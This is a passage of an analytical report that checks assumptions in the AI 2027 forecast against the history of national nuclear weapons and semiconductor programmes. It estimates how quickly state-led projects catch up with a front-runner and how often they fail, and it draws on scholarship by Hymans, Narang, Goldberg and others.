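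The speed of these measures depends on who has to agree. The White House needed less than a week to announce a task force and about three months to reach the first deadline for the companies. Genesis took eight months from its launch to its first projects. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face most of its rules until July 2028. The White House can evidently set up a committee as quickly as one forms in *AI 2027*, but it is too early to tell whether the task force will change how any company trains its models.

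### What Beijing has done

The 34% figure does not apply to China. Some of the obstacles participants saw, such as getting money from Congress or a preference for free markets, are weaker there. But in China, too, the most capable engineers work for companies, and the government would face the same problem of getting rivals to cooperate.

Beijing's main published policy is the AI Plus plan of August 2025. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reads it as a plan for diffusion, or spreading AI through the economy. Under the plan, he writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, China would be about halfway to integrating AI into six critical sectors within a year or so and would complete an AI-powered industrial revolution within a decade. The plan depends on the initiative of local governments, many of which are short of cash, and Singer warns that they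 may waste money competing with one another. A plan like this spreads compute across provinces and industries, whereas the mobilisation in *AI 2027* concentrates it in one project.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, continue in the same direction. They call for AI Plus across the economy and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. In August 2025, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. That makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants customers for its own chipmakers than for one racing to build the best model by 2027, which would have wanted every chip it could get.

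Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, another American research organisation, think that Beijing is pursuing general AI, meaning systems that match people across most tasks. The two views are partly compatible, since a state can spread today's models while its companies work on better ones. Singer himself describes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as strong developers. In forecasts, the disagreement matters most for the concentration share. If Beijing's priority is diffusion, most chips will go to running models for factories, offices and apps, and the largest project will get far less than the 67% that the AI Futures Project assumes.

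The Chinese mobilisation that *AI 2027* places in mid-2026 has not been confirmed. China's published plans do not include a merger of the leading companies' research, a single national project or a transfer of half the country's compute. But the plans date from 2025, so they cannot rule out a change of course the following summer, which Beijing might not announce. Chips can also move without appearing in any plan. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that he said he had not known of it. A merger would be harder to hide than a shipment of chips, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably stop releasing rival models.

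## What do nuclear weapons programmes show about the speed of catching up?

Neither the United States nor China has openly run a national project to build frontier AI, so evidence on how fast such projects catch up has to come from other technologies. Nuclear weapons programmes are a good place to start because governments ran them directly and usually gave them high priority, and historians can roughly date the start and end of most of them.

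### Dates and lags

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 states that launched a dedicated nuclear weapons project, meaning that their top leaders decided to get the bomb and not just to keep the option open. His list mostly follows a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. Ten of the projects succeeded. Hymans measures the time from the decision to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapon if the state did not test one.

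| State | Decision | First test or usable weapon | Years taken | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | 7 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | 15 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 19 |
| Israel | 1958 | 1973 (untested) | 15 | 28 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | 29 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1990 (untested) | 18 | 45 |
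| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 (no confirmed test) | 5 | 34 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | 29 | 64 |

No follower was faster than the front-runner, although every follower knew that a bomb was possible. Based on these times, the speed ratio was 0.75 for the Soviet Union, 0.5 for Britain and France, 0.33 for China and about 0.1 for North Korea. The American time is hard to match, since the United States built its bomb during a world war and with British help. Still, these cases do not support forecasts that a follower will beat the front-runner's time because it can copy.

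Most of the lag behind the United States came from deciding late to build a bomb. China tested its bomb 19 years after the United States because it started 13 years later and took six years longer. France started 12 years later and took three years longer, Britain four and three, and the Soviet Union three and one. A forecaster who looks only at how long projects take would miss more than half of the lag in all four cases.

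### Why the dates are disputed

The start of a nuclear weapons programme can be hard to date because governments rarely announce the decision to build a bomb, and some make it gradually. North Korea is the hardest case. According to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), co-written by the political scientist Vipin Narang, Pyongyang asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a weapons programme in the early 1960s, and both refused. Kim Il Sung ordered work on a home-built reactor at the end of the 1970s. Hymans dates the programme from 1980, but in a 2012 interview with The Diplomat he said North Korea had been trying for at least 30 years and probably more like 50. The end date is also debatable, because the first test, in 2006, produced such a small explosion that Hymans counts it as a failure and uses the next test, in 2009, instead.

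Israel and Pakistan have disputed dates too. Kroenig writes in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967, which would cut its time from 15 years to nine. According to the review *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2023), Mansoor Ahmed's history of the Pakistani programme runs from 1968 to the tests of May 1998, which would lengthen Pakistan's time from 18 years to 30.

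Researchers also disagree about which states belong on the list. Singh and Way include Argentina, but Hymans drops it because his own research found that it never had a weapons project. He adds Yugoslavia because its president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, whereas Singh and Way thought it had only explored the idea. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons, though another summary of the paper gives 16 launches. Definitions of success also vary. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) counts a state as a nuclear power only when it has a device it can deliver, so a test is neither necessary nor sufficient.

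### Later projects were slower and failed more often

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded. Hymans puts their average time at about seven years, though the figures in the table average 7.6. Only three of the ten projects that began in 1970 or later succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Governments abandoned six, and Iran's was still unfinished after 26 years when Hymans published. Most experts had expected bombs to get easier to build. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked for the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that any well-industrialised society with enough money and determination could get one in less than three years.

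The fall in the success rate is better supported than the rise in the average time, because the later average comes from only three projects, which took five, 18 and 29 years. If North Korea's project is dated from 1962, roughly in line with Hymans's remark about 50 years, it took 47 years and belongs in the earlier group. The earlier average then rises to 12.5 years and the later one falls to 11.5, so the slowdown disappears. But the success rates move further apart, to eight out of eight before 1970 and two out of nine afterwards.

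### From weak institutions to delay

Hymans thinks the main cause lies inside the states that tried to build nuclear weapons. His 2013 essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* gives the briefest version of the argument, using two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. A "legal-rational" state has rules and habits that keep politicians out of technical decisions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one man rules through personal ties, and officials expect him to interfere. Most early projects were in legal-rational states, and most later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

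The argument then runs as follows:

1. Weak institutions make it easy for a political leader to overrule the experts. In a legal-rational state this would be costly and would break accepted norms.
2. A leader who badly wants the bomb meddles more than one who does not care much about it.
3. Scientists and engineers lose control of their own work. Flatterers get promoted over good engineers, and technical choices start to follow ideology or the leader's convenience.
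4. Mistakes go uncorrected and morale falls, so the project slows down and may fail.

Hymans argues that neopatrimonial states usually take much longer to build a bomb, and fail much more often, than analysts expect, but he does not claim that they can never succeed. He tests the argument on Iraq and China, which at first look like counterexamples because Iraq seemed to have come within months of a bomb and China got one quickly under Mao Zedong.

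In 1981 Israel bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor that, in Hymans's view, was not a real threat. The attack angered Iraq's scientists, and they were enthusiastic when Saddam Hussein ordered them to build a weapon. Over the following years, distrustful and domineering treatment wore down their enthusiasm. Hymans told The Diplomat that the scientists never felt secure in their posts and split into factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

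In May 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the project. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013) summarises Hymans's account of what happened next. Kamel switched the project to a different production method, set unrealistic deadlines, and bought from black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreigners. Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he launched a crash programme to build a single bomb, but it made almost no progress. By the end of the war in 1991, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars and was nowhere near a weapon.

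China in the 1950s was poor, isolated and in turmoil, but it tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target date. Hymans gives much of the credit to the programme head, General Nie Rongzhen, who valued expertise over political reliability and shielded his staff from Mao's campaigns. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many of the programme's top scientists to work on farms. If Nie had only met his target, the test would have been due in the middle of that upheaval, and Hymans doubts that China would have had a bomb even ten years later. The Cultural Revolution stalled China's nuclear submarine project.

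Hymans also sees an institutional reason for the difference. The Chinese Communist Party was a real organisation that could sometimes restrain Mao, whereas nobody in Iraq could restrain Saddam.

### Objections

Three scholars reviewed Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). All three accepted that projects had slowed and that management mattered, but two doubted the link between management and state institutions. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the three, pointed out that the Soviet Union was neopatrimonial and still ran the second-fastest project in history. He also thought Hymans had dismissed leaders' motivation too quickly. The United States built its bomb during a world war, while Brazil's need for one shrank as its surroundings became safer. Hymans replied that his list includes only states that had already committed themselves, and that Mao's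 enthusiasm both helped and harmed the Chinese project. In France, several prime ministers tried to abandon the 1954 decision to build a bomb, but it was ready in just over five years.

Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, questioned the Iraqi case. Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist in charge, who insisted on an unproven method and kept his teams from sharing information. Iraq also lacked skilled technicians and had weak industry. The same regime also produced working missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans answered that Saddam had always controlled the scientists and that Kamel only made this much worse. The timing supports Kampani, because Kamel's arrival in 1987 cannot explain the lack of results before it.

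Fuhrmann's review also allows a rough test of the theory. Hymans uses an index of government capacity as a stand-in for the quality of institutions, and Fuhrmann lists the ten states with low scores. Four of those ten built a bomb, in 16.5 years on average. Six of the other seven succeeded, in 6.5 years on average. This gap is about as wide as the one between early and late projects. It also accounts for South Africa, which started late but scored well and took five years. However, Hymans calls the index very crude, and India is among the low scorers although he considers its bureaucracy strong. He also corrected the book's correlation between the index and project efficiency from 0.77 to −0.57, so the index explains about a third of the variation in efficiency.

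Hibbs agrees that the case studies show the value of good management, but notes that Hymans has a far more ambitious aim, a general theory of how efficient nuclear projects are. The Chinese case suggests why such a theory is hard to build. If one gifted programme head can overcome weak institutions, a forecaster needs to know about that person as well as the state, and outsiders may not learn who ran a secret project until years later.

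The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraq and Libya, also blames weak states. In her account, summarised in Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016), Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi weakened state institutions to protect their own power and then could not manage or monitor their nuclear programmes. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* explains that she blames neglect, whereas Hymans blames meddling. Unsupervised scientists built private fiefdoms and told their leaders what they wanted to hear. Her account fits Kampani's point about Iraq before 1987 better than Hymans's theory does.

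Braut-Hegghammer also thinks Iraq came much closer to success than Hymans does. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, she argues that Iraq almost succeeded, that Libya did not come close, and that state capacity was crucial to both outcomes. Both scholars treat Libya as a clear failure. Libya bought a complete set of production equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Hymans writes that when international inspectors came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in its packing crates.

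North Korea is a problem for both theories. Hymans called it the ideal example of a neopatrimonial state and predicted that it would continue at a "snail's pace". But in 2017 it tested a device with an estimated yield well above 100 kilotons, and missiles of intercontinental range. Braut-Hegghammer classes North Korea as a strong state, so her theory would not cover it. Narang and his co-author find that classification hard to reconcile with the famine of the 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people. Hymans's theory fits the 29 years North Korea took to get a first working bomb, but not what followed. A forecaster who takes a slow start as proof of permanent incompetence could make the same mistake.

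### Pressure, help and strategy

Other researchers look outside the state for the cause of the slowdown. Export controls and inspections are the obvious candidates, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Hymans replies that inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, long after the slowdown began. International inspectors and Western intelligence agencies did not know about Iraq's project until after the 1991 war. He accepts that controls have had some effect in recent years. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes a trade-off that may have slowed some states. A civilian nuclear industry improves a country's technical skills, but it also makes a weapons project easier to detect and the country more vulnerable to sanctions.

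Money mattered less than one might expect. Iraq spent a billion dollars and achieved very little, and the states that built a bomb were poorer per head when they started than the states that failed.

States may also hold back because they fear attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state needs both a reason to build a bomb and a chance to do so without provoking a preventive war. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) codes each state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection its allies gave it. North Korea fits their theory only partly. It took the threat of an American attack seriously in the early 1990s and again in 2003. In the 1990s it froze part of its programme, after receiving inducements as well as threats, but in 2003 it carried on.

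Hymans argues that attacks and sabotage can backfire. The Israeli raid of 1981 motivated Iraq's scientists, and students at top universities reportedly switched to nuclear subjects after a young Iranian engineer was assassinated. But outside force probably did end some projects. Iraq's stopped with the 1991 war, and Syria's apparently stopped after Israel bombed a reactor site in 2007. These are two of the six abandoned projects in Hymans's data, and nobody can be sure what either state would have achieved if left alone. Hymans thinks Saddam had already given up on his scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait.

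Strategy may matter as much as management. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four approaches:

- **Hedging:** the state develops the ability to build a bomb but puts off the decision.
- **Sprinting:** the state openly builds one as fast as it can.
- **Hiding:** the state builds one in secret.
- **Sheltered pursuit:** the state builds one under the protection of a more powerful ally.

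According to NDU Press (2024), Narang argues that only major powers can sprint, and they all have nuclear weapons already. Sprinters are too big or too advanced for others to stop, according to an Arms Control Association review of his book. On this account, the early projects were fast because great powers could work in the open, and many later ones were slow because weaker states had to hide. It is hard to separate this explanation from Hymans's using these cases, since most of the states that could sprint also had strong institutions.

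Foreign help is another possible cause. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology are an important factor in which states get weapons. France gave Israel such help from 1959 to 1965. However, North Korea's first bomb owed little to foreign suppliers, and Libya got almost nowhere with a great deal of help. Hymans argues that help speeds up well-run projects much more than badly run ones, which would explain Libya and Israel. A forecaster could apply this without choosing between the two theories, by asking whether a follower can make use of what it buys or steals.

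### Counting the projects that failed

Ten bomb projects began in 1970 or later, and the three that succeeded took about 17 years on average. A forecaster who used that average to estimate how long a new project would take would leave out the other seven, which spent a total of 107 years without producing a bomb: Libya (33 years), Iran (26), Yugoslavia (13), Brazil (12), Iraq (9), South Korea (8) and Syria (6).

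To include them, the forecaster can take each success in turn and count how many projects had lasted at least that long. All ten lasted at least five years, and one (South Africa) succeeded at that point, leaving nine-tenths without a bomb. Only four lasted at least 18 years, and one (Pakistan) succeeded then, so the share without a bomb falls to three-quarters of nine-tenths, or 67.5%. Two lasted at least 29 years, and one (North Korea) succeeded then, which halves the share to about 34%.

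| Years since the decision | Projects that lasted this long | Successes | Estimated chance of a bomb by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| 29 | 2 | 1 | 66% |

The estimated chance of building a bomb within 20 years is 33%. A forecaster who looked only at the three successes would have said 67%, because two of them took less than 20 years. The time by which a project is more likely than not to have succeeded rises from 18 years to 29. These numbers are rough because there are so few cases, especially in the last row.

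Medical researchers use the same method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, when patients leave a trial early. It assumes that the projects that stopped had the same prospects as those that continued. That is doubtful here, because governments tend to drop projects that are going badly. If every abandoned project counts as a permanent failure, only two of the ten states (20%) had a bomb within 20 years. The 20% figure suits forecasts that allow for a government giving up. The 33% figure is closer to the odds for a government that never gives up, and is probably too high even for that.

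The choice of reference class matters more than the correction. Six of the seven projects from before 1970 produced a bomb within ten years, compared with one of the ten later projects. A forecaster who starts from the earlier group therefore needs a reason to think the country in question is more like Britain in 1946 than Iraq in 1982.

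## When have state-led chip programmes caught up?

A nuclear weapons project is finished once the bomb works, but a chip programme has to keep advancing because chipmakers bring out a denser generation every two to four years. A country can therefore match the best chip of a few years ago and still be as far behind as ever. Chips also have to sell, so a factory whose costs are above the market price loses money on every chip, whereas a government can pay any price for a bomb.

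In this section, reaching the frontier means mass-producing the most advanced chips of at least one major type at a competitive cost. Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. Engineers label generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, by the number of bits a chip holds, from 1K (about a thousand) in 1970 to 64K, 1M and beyond. They label generations of logic chips in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes.

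### Japan: two generations at once

Japan's government was involved in chips long before its best-known programme. In the 1950s the trade ministry, MITI, decided which companies could license foreign technology. It also forced changes in 40% of the agreements submitted to it (Goldberg, Juhász et al., 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). From 1962 it ran a series of computer and chip projects, but the companies kept falling behind. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) reports that they were closing the gap in 1K DRAM when American companies moved to 4K, and had nearly mastered 4K when the Americans moved to 16K.

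Shoji Tanaka, a University of Tokyo professor, led the committee that called for a Japanese national effort in December 1974. He recalls in Shimura's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* that Japan was only just starting to produce 1K chips when news of a 1M chip arrived from the United States. Intel had introduced its 1K chip in 1970, so Japan was about four years behind in production. The committee's call led to the VLSI (very-large-scale integration) project, which ran from 1976 to 1980 and brought together five rival companies. It cost about 73 billion yen, of which the state paid 29 billion, according to Japan's economy ministry, METI.

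Shin thinks the important change was in strategy. The companies began developing 16K and 64K chips at the same time, instead of chasing only the current generation. They had a 64K chip in 1979, about when the Americans did, and made it better and more cheaply. In 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. The best American supplier's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese supplier's. Japanese companies overtook American ones in 64K sales in 1981, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

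Japan therefore reached the frontier in memory five years after the VLSI project began, and 19 years after MITI's first project. It stayed there until the 1990s, when South Korean companies overtook it. Later attempts to regain the lead went badly. In 2005 the government asked Hitachi, Toshiba and Renesas to share one advanced factory, but the companies concluded it would be unprofitable and dropped the plan the next year, according to CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*.

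### South Korea: a private gamble with public help

In the early 1980s the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, advised the government against building a chip industry. It argued in a confidential report that one needed a population above 100 million, income above $10,000 a head and a home market that bought more than half its output. In East Asia, only Japan met those conditions. Lee Byung-chul, the founder of Samsung, decided in February 1983 to make memory chips anyway.

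Samsung's move into memory chips nearly failed, according to Kim (1996) in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*. Samsung licensed designs from the American company Micron and had a 64K chip by November 1983, four years after the Japanese and Americans. Within a year of its first sales, the price fell from about $3 to $0.30. By the end of 1986 Samsung's chip business had lost about $250 million, which the group's other companies covered. The business recovered because a trade dispute led to a 1986 agreement with Washington, under which Japan's government made its chipmakers cut production and raise prices. Samsung then recouped five years of investment in a single year.

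Samsung also made two good technical bets. It moved early to 8-inch wafers, the discs on which chips are made. The new equipment cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but produced 1.8 times as much, and discounts during a recession halved the extra cost. Samsung also stacked memory cells above the chip's surface instead of digging them into it. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose digging and had to switch midway. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, nine years after Lee's decision. Korea passed Japan in memory chips as a whole in 1999, briefly lost first place, and has held it since 2002.

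The state later paid for part of this. Between 1986 and 1989 it put about $50 million into a project to develop 4M DRAM, and the companies put in about $47 million. Samsung refused to share its know-how, so the planned joint research never happened. Instead, officials gave more subsidised credit to companies that met their research goals and cut funds for those that missed them. The companies finished early, and Samsung's lag fell to six months. Kim concludes that Samsung would have developed the chip without the project, but more slowly.

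### Taiwan: an industry the state founded

Taiwan had no conglomerates on Samsung's scale, so its government took the first risks itself. In 1976 the state's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed an ageing production process from the American company RCA and sent engineers there to learn it. ITRI ran a pilot plant, then handed the technology to new companies. One of them was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. The government put up about half of TSMC's capital, and the Dutch company Philips put up more than a quarter and also supplied technology.

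TSMC began two or more generations behind. It had roughly caught up with the best manufacturers by the early 2000s, and it passed Intel with its 7 nm process in 2018. Taiwan therefore reached the frontier about 25 years after the RCA licence and has stayed there. Government involvement shrank as the companies grew, and the state's role changed from "that of father to friend", according to a description quoted by Goldberg and colleagues.

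### The Soviet Union and China: copying and late factories

In the 1960s Soviet officials ordered their engineers to copy American chips, and they kept doing so until the country collapsed. Engineers could open an imported chip and trace its circuits, but they could not see the temperatures, chemical recipes and cleaning routines that made it reliable. Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind. If a team needs five years to reproduce a chip and a new generation appears every two years, the finished copy is two or three generations old. The Soviet Union began a few years behind and was still at least five years behind in the 1980s. Western export controls on equipment also contributed to the lag.

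In the 1990s, China tried to catch up by buying factories. Project 908 began in 1990 and planned a production line for chips with features 0.9 microns wide, using technology bought from an American company. Approvals, purchasing and construction took about seven years, by which time the leading chipmakers' features were less than a third as wide. Project 909 began in the mid-1990s with a budget of about 10 billion yuan and NEC as its partner. It moved much faster, opening a factory in Shanghai in 1999 with a process about four years old. The factory mainly made memory chips for NEC, so it lost money when memory prices collapsed in 2001. Neither project brought China to the frontier, but Project 909 left it with a working company, Hua Hong.

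Wuhan Hongxin was a worse failure. The company started in 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan on 14 nm and 7 nm production, and local officials backed it before it had made any chips. It hired a former head of research at TSMC. By 2020 it had run out of money after spending about 15 billion yuan, and the local government took over its unfinished factory.

### What the successful programmes had that the others lacked

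The economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that Korean subsidies worked because the government attached conditions to them. Companies received more cheap credit if they met their targets, especially for exports, and less if they missed them. Exports make a good test because foreign customers have no reason to buy bad products. By this standard, Wuhan Hongxin's subsidy lacked a test. However, Amsden's argument explains Korea's success in chips only indirectly, because Samsung entered the industry without meaningful state support and the rewards in the 4M project depended on research results, not exports.

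Foreign technology is the factor most consistently associated with catching up. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that developed a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology. Between 1983 and 1985, Korea's three chipmakers signed 22 technology alliances, mostly with American companies. Japanese companies shared much less with them because they expected future competition. But the Chinese projects of the 1990s also had foreign licences, so a licence is not enough on its own.

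Engineers can bring knowledge that a licence does not include. Many Koreans who had studied in the United States in the 1970s came home in the 1980s and led development at Samsung, according to the Korean Cultural Center (2026). Samsung also opened a development company in Silicon Valley. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. In 2001, a senior Samsung engineer moved to the struggling chipmaker Hynix and introduced Samsung's production methods, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery.

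Demanding customers also taught companies what to fix. Korean companies exported about 90% of their chips in 1989. Hyundai, a poor performer at first, learned to make 256K chips by producing them for Texas Instruments. A single large buyer can be enough at the start. The American armed forces bought 72% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1965, but American companies later sold to computer makers who compared prices and defects, customers that Soviet chipmakers never had to win over.

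### Would the companies have succeeded anyway?

The economist Douglas Irwin doubts that Japan's government mattered much, calling the usual account of MITI's role "wholly exaggerated" in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996). Japanese chipmakers probably had easier access to capital through their banks, while their American rivals faced high interest rates, a strong dollar and quality problems. The figures partly support him. METI puts subsidies to the participating companies at no more than 0.3–0.5% of their sales between 1973 and 1984. Between 1973 and 1978 Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8% of their sales on factories and equipment, mostly with their own money, against 12% for American ones. Shin adds that only 15–20% of the VLSI budget went to joint laboratories. He still thinks the project mattered because it turned the companies towards the next generation, and doing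 that would not have taken much money.

Korean accounts of the state's role conflict. K-Developedia, an online archive of Korean development policy, describes a government that picked Samsung and a few other firms and gave them substantial support. ETRI (2015), the state research institute that ran the 4M project, credits itself with leading the work on three generations of memory. Kim's chronology is more convincing for the early years, because the state's main project began more than three years after Samsung's entry. Goldberg and colleagues cite figures showing that the government paid for most Korean chip research through the 1980s, but research was a small part of the cost of entry. In 1984 and 1985, Samsung's chip investment was about three times its chip revenue.

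The best evidence on the Korean state comes from an earlier programme. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) studied the heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973–1979, when the government steered cheap loans to six sectors, including electronics. He compared targeted and untargeted manufacturing industries each year from 1967 to 1986. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the gap that opened after 1973 measures the policy's effect. He also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad.

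Korea's targeted industries increased output by over 100% more than its other industries did, and their labour productivity ended up more than 15% higher. The gains lasted after the drive ended. Planners may have picked industries that were about to grow anyway, though military needs drove much of the choice and foreign lenders had been pessimistic. The World Bank, for example, had said Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. But planners also used Japan's experience as a guide to what might work, so their choice of industries could still explain some of the gains.

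Lane's results do not cover Samsung's memory business, which began four years after the drive ended. But Shin says the drive gave the conglomerates the money and managers they later used to enter chips. So even if the sceptic is right that Samsung needed little help in 1983, it might not have reached that position without the state. Taiwan is the hardest case for the sceptic, because it had no large private companies to enter the industry.

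Goldberg and colleagues examined why subsidies might help. Using price and sales data for contract chipmakers from 2004 to 2019, they estimated a learning rate of around 22%. By the usual definition, the cost of a chip falls by that much each time a factory's total output to date doubles. A front-runner that has made eight times as many chips as a follower would then have less than half the follower's cost per chip, so a subsidy can help the follower through the early period when its costs are high. They also found that some learning crosses borders, probably through shared customers, suppliers and licences. They used an economic model to infer costs from prices, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

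The study also suggests that a lack of money does not explain China's lag. Between 2010 and 2022, China committed $42 to chip policies for every $1,000 of its average annual GDP, and South Korea committed $51. But most of the Korean figure is a single package announced in 2021, long after Korea had caught up, and records of Chinese spending are poor. A better explanation, which Goldberg and colleagues take from the political scientist John Minnich, is weak bargaining power. Until the 2010s, China's purchases of chips for its own use were too small to make foreign companies trade technology for access to its market.

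### China's current drive

China's current effort began in 2014, when the government set up a national chip investment fund known as the Big Fund. Its first phase had 138.7 billion yuan. The second, in 2019, had about 200 billion, and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion ($47 billion). A new factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), so the third phase could fully fund only two. Provinces and cities have added hundreds of billions of yuan. The government aimed for China to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In 2020 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made about 16%, and the country also missed the 2025 target by a wide margin.

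The country's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has done better than that figure suggests. It began 28 nm production in 2015 and 14 nm production in 2019, in each case four years after TSMC's equivalent. In 2022 analysts found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, three or four years after TSMC began making such chips. Over this period SMIC kept pace with TSMC but did not gain on it.

SMIC's next step, from 7 nm to 5 nm, has been slower. It was making 7 nm chips and a limited number at 5 nm in early 2026, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). A trade publication had reported volume production at 5 nm in December 2025, but nobody had yet clearly found a 5 nm chip made at commercial scale in a Chinese product. SMIC has taken at least four years over a step that took TSMC two, so its speed ratio is 0.5 at best. Its lag has grown to more than five years. Export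 controls are an obvious cause, since they keep SMIC from buying the newest (EUV) lithography machines.

American Affairs is more optimistic about the rest of the industry. It argues that the controls gave Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese equipment they had previously avoided, and it expects new factories to be able to use 50% domestic tools by 2028. It estimates that China's advanced capacity could approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The founder of Huawei, which is building its own chip factories, aims for about 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. American Affairs considers that attainable in some areas.

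Japan and Korea caught up in memory chips, and China is closest there too. Asia News Network's *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* reports that the Chinese manufacturer YMTC makes storage chips with 232 layers and is ahead of its Korean rivals in one bonding technique. Within memory, China is furthest behind in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips need. The Chinese company CXMT was preparing to make the HBM3 generation in 2026, when Korean companies were already selling the improved HBM3E in volume and preparing HBM4.

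The drive also shows that a government with plenty of money can struggle to spend it. Corruption scandals at the Big Fund made officials cautious, and the third phase paid out slowly. The economic planning commission and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang back Huawei as the centre of the industry, but the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence. SMIC has to divide its scarce advanced capacity between Huawei and a growing number of rival chip designers. By early 2026 Ding's office was coordinating policy more firmly, but it had taken a long time to establish its authority.

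### A base rate that counts the failures

| Programme | State money | Lag at the start | Years to the frontier | Stayed there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, VLSI project (1976) | 29 billion yen | About 4 years | 5 | Until the 1990s |
| South Korea, memory (1983) | About $50 million for 4M DRAM, from 1986 | About 4 years | 9 | Yes |
| Taiwan, ITRI and TSMC (1976) | Pilot plant, half of TSMC's capital | Several years | About 25 | Yes |
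| Soviet Union, copying (1960s) | Whole industry | A few years | Never | – |
| China, Project 908 (1990) | About 2 billion yuan | About 10 years | Never | – |
| China, Project 909 (mid-1990s) | About 10 billion yuan | Several years | Never | – |
| Japan, shared factory (2005) | Little before cancellation | About 1–2 years | Never | – |
| China, Wuhan Hongxin (2017) | Part of 15 billion yuan spent | No existing production | Never | – |
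| China, Big Fund (2014) | About 690 billion yuan over three phases | About 4 years | Not after 12 | – |

Three of the nine programmes reached the frontier (33%), two of them within ten years (22%). If the Big Fund drive eventually succeeds, the first figure rises to 44%. Excluding Korea, whose entry Kim considers private, leaves two of eight (25%). Counting countries instead of programmes gives three of five, but this merges China's four attempts into one and so overstates the odds for a government making a new attempt, which can fail as earlier ones did. The list omits Europe's programmes of the 1980s and India's repeated attempts, which would probably lower the rate. It may also miss small failures, which tend to leave few records.

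The choice of start date matters as much here as it did for nuclear weapons. Samsung had been in the chip business for nine years when it made its first 64K chip, according to Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*, so Korea's catch-up could equally be counted as taking 18 years instead of nine. Japan's could be counted as 19 instead of five. With these earlier start dates, no programme reached the frontier within ten years.

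All three successes were American allies whose companies could license technology from American firms. The closest completed precedent for a country without that access is the Soviet Union, so a forecaster should start below a 22% chance of success within ten years.

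## When have state-led aerospace programmes caught up?

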